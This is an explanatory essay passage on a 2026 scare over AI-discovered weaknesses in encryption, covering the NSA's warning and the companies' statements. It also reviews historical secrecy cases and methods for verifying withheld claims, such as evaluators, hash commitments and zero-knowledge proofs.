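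Outsiders could check this result. About two dozen cryptographers had recently formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to examine such claims, and five members spoke to Fortune, whose interviews are summarized in the Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM thought researchers might improve the attack but saw a very large gap between the theory and anything practical. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said some lattice designs now looked more secure than before.

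The scare seemed to be over by 1 December, when Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, accused Anthropic of spreading panic to promote itself.

The next day the NSA announced that AI companies had privately told the government about recent discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a significant threat. It urged the people who run and supply the government's most sensitive networks to move to post-quantum encryption immediately.

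The NSA and two other government cybersecurity offices also issued a calmer statement. After consulting the companies, they concluded that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in question. This reassurance is narrower than it may seem, because the statement would still be accurate if the threat were immediate but confined to a few systems, or if it would affect nearly everyone in two years.

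A few hours later, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle published a joint statement. They strongly supported the government's advice and said they were helping organizations to follow it, but did not describe any discovery. On social media, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal", but added "we can't give you all the details yet", according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

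Many reports conflated the NSA's warning with Anthropic's papers, but a US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery. The official declined to name the companies that had made the disclosures, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which reprints the Journal's report.

| | Anthropic's published result | The discoveries behind the NSA's warning |
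|---|---|---|
| Date made public | 30 November | 2 December, without details |
| Source | An unreleased version of Claude | Unnamed AI companies |
| What they affect | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards | "Some" systems in use, not named |
| Equipment an attacker needs | A quantum computer far beyond any that exists | Not disclosed |
| Can outsiders check them? | Yes, from the papers | No |

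### What outsiders could infer, and what came out later

Nic Carter, who invests in cryptocurrency companies, noticed that the NSA was still recommending lattice methods. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that he saw two possible explanations: either someone had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, or the NSA was generally worried about the claimed lattice result.

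The official's remark to the Journal counts against the second explanation. The NSA would also be unlikely to rush everyone towards lattice methods if it had just learned they were broken. But its advice is weak evidence for the first explanation, because it had been giving the same advice for years. New purchases for national security systems had to meet its post-quantum rules from 1 January 2027 anyway, and an executive order earlier in 2026 had brought the federal deadline for completing the change forward from 2035 to 2030.

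The form of the warning is somewhat better evidence that the companies had found something important. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, described such an NSA warning as "quite rare". An agency that seldom issues such warnings is like the officials in the second column of the withdrawal table, who rarely act without a real danger. But Persichetti's remark doesn't show which systems are weak or how much computing power an attack would take.

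Some accounts claimed more than the evidence supported. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, goes well beyond the NSA's words, since a discovery can weaken a system without breaking it. Tangermann also reports that Prince told people to assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was compromised. This seemed to contradict the agencies' statement, though Prince may have meant only that people should plan as if it were compromised. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

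A little more came out over the next two days, all from unnamed people. The Financial Times reported that unpublished breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning. According to Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), a Turkish account of these reports, sources said that RSA-2048 was not at urgent risk. The technology companies that had been briefed were asking the government for more detail, so even some of the companies that would have to make the repairs apparently didn't know enough.

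The New York Times reported on 3 December that some weeks earlier, before the rumours began, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Under the reported request, any further work would go to a small team in close contact with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this by 4 December (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

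If the companies agreed to such a pause, an outsider could no longer take a month of silence as a sign that they had found nothing. A pause might also delay good news, since three of Anthropic's four papers strengthened the case for lattice methods.

There is a good reason to keep the discovery itself secret for now. Spies already store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and upgrading the encryption can't protect those copies. Publishing a new method of attack could expose all those messages at once.

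The case for hiding the name of the affected system is weaker. If it were named, attackers would know where to look, but a hospital with a small budget would also know which equipment to replace first. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. That advice is of some practical help, but readers can't tell which of these methods, if any, the new discovery affects.

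Aaronson's guess that the companies had unpublished cryptographic results now looks correct. There is no public evidence for the rumour about factoring. Walsh was right that Anthropic's papers did not threaten anyone's bank account, but he wrote before the NSA revealed that other discoveries existed.

### GPT-2 and the hydrogen bomb article

People can learn more about a withheld model after the secrecy ends, as they did with GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model, which wrote fluent paragraphs, in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the next nine months, and two graduate students built a similar model in August. In November OpenAI released the full version and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

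Anyone could then check what GPT-2 could do, and its writing was about as good as OpenAI had claimed. It was still unclear whether OpenAI had been right to withhold it. The lack of misuse might mean the fear was exaggerated, the delay had helped people prepare, or the model wasn't good enough to be worth misusing. Releasing a model lets people test the first premise of the case for restriction, but it doesn't show what would have happened after an earlier release.

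In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced the explanation together from unclassified documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The US government tried to stop publication. It argued that the article contained information that was secret under the Atomic Energy Act, even though Morland had never had access to classified papers. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to publish it.

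The government made part of its case in secret statements and closed hearings. Morland and his editors refused security clearances because the conditions would have limited what they could write, so they couldn't attend the closed hearings about their own article. Readers could judge even less, because they had neither the article nor the government's reasons for suppressing it. Warren thought the article probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but he feared a mistaken ruling could contribute to nuclear war.

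In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. Readers could then see that it explained a general principle and left out most of the engineering. Nobody has publicly shown that the article helped any country build a bomb, but a government that had used it would be unlikely to say so.

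### How outsiders could learn more

Some methods let people check a claim without giving everyone the dangerous knowledge. They differ a good deal in how much the public learns and how soon.

Officials can compare the restricted model with public ones, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it tried to reproduce the disputed demonstration on eight models. For the December discovery, a tester who already knew the secret could ask public models to look for weaknesses in the same system, without hints. If a public model found the weakness in an afternoon, the public would learn that keeping it secret had little value. Failure would be less informative, because another user might prompt the model better. The comparison also covers only the item tested, so it can't show what other knowledge the restricted model contains.

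Outside testers can examine abilities that the public can't see. SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute have both tested advanced models and published some of their results, which gives the public an assessment from someone with less to gain from the model's release. But developers usually decide which version testers get and for how long, and testers may have to keep the most important details confidential. Developers could help by keeping an exact copy of every model they withdraw, with its safeguards unchanged, and letting approved testers return to it when they have better methods.

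Embedded evaluators would work inside the company over a long period. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to such an arrangement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Embedded evaluators could see models that never reach the public, and could notice if a company ran ten tests and reported only the two most favorable. The public would benefit only if the evaluators could publish their conclusions without the company's approval. Nuclear inspectors have a legal right of access, but evaluators who rely on a voluntary promise may lose access after writing an embarrassing report.

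Delayed disclosure eventually gives the public the evidence itself. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. Prince indicated that the researchers who made the December discovery had also given the industry time to prepare. An unrepaired danger may justify a longer delay, but without a fixed review date, the evidence can easily stay secret permanently.

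For about 20 years, the public could not tell whether some unexplained numbers in an encryption standard were meant to protect it or to weaken it. IBM had designed the standard in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, and critics suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 two academics published a powerful new kind of attack and found that the standard resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 one of IBM's designers confirmed that his team had known about the attack since 1974, had chosen the numbers to resist it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request.

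A developer can also keep a document private and publish its digital fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the text. Changing even one comma changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different document with the same one. When the developer releases the document, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The developer should add some random characters to the document before calculating the fingerprint. Without them, an outsider could guess a short text and check each guess against the fingerprint.

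Long before computers, scientists had a rough way to record a discovery without revealing it. In 1610 Galileo sent Johannes Kepler a jumble of letters that concealed a discovery about Saturn. Kepler tried to unscramble it and wrongly concluded that Galileo had found two moons of Mars. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, it published digital fingerprints of its reports on many unrepaired flaws and promised to reveal the details after repairs.

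Until a document is published, the public can learn from its fingerprint only that some document exists. Afterwards, the fingerprint proves that the developer wrote those words by a certain date, but not that they were true. A developer could seal two contradictory reports and later open only the one that turned out to be right. To prevent this, the developer would have to state in advance how many documents it had sealed and when it would open each. A government that withdraws a model could seal its reasons in the same way, so that it couldn't invent better ones later.

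Sometimes a developer can prove a claim immediately by showing a result and hiding the method. Someone who could break RSA-2048 could publish the two prime factors of a well-known test number, and anyone could check them by multiplying. The Straits Times reports that the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis used Claude in September to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. A 2048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much computing, by the usual rough estimate for the best published method, so this success doesn't suggest that RSA-2048 is close to being broken.

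A zero-knowledge proof does something similar for claims that are harder to demonstrate. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. His friend then says whether he swapped them. The chance of her getting it right 20 times in a row by guessing is about one in a million. If she does, he has good reason to believe that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

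Google used a far more elaborate proof of this kind in spring 2026, after it greatly improved a method for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography with a quantum computer. Cloudflare and Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* both report that Google proved it had the method without revealing it. Cloudflare had not seen the method, but the result helped persuade it to change expensive plans. It moved its own deadline for full post-quantum security to 2029, citing Google's result and another company's published estimate, according to *Cloudflare Joins Google* (2026).

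The AI companies might be able to do the same for the December discovery, if it is a precise mathematical method. The proof would also show attackers that such a method exists, though the NSA has already told them nearly as much. A claim that a model could help someone make a pathogen is not a mathematical statement, so nobody can prove it this way, and the public would still have to trust the people who tested the model.
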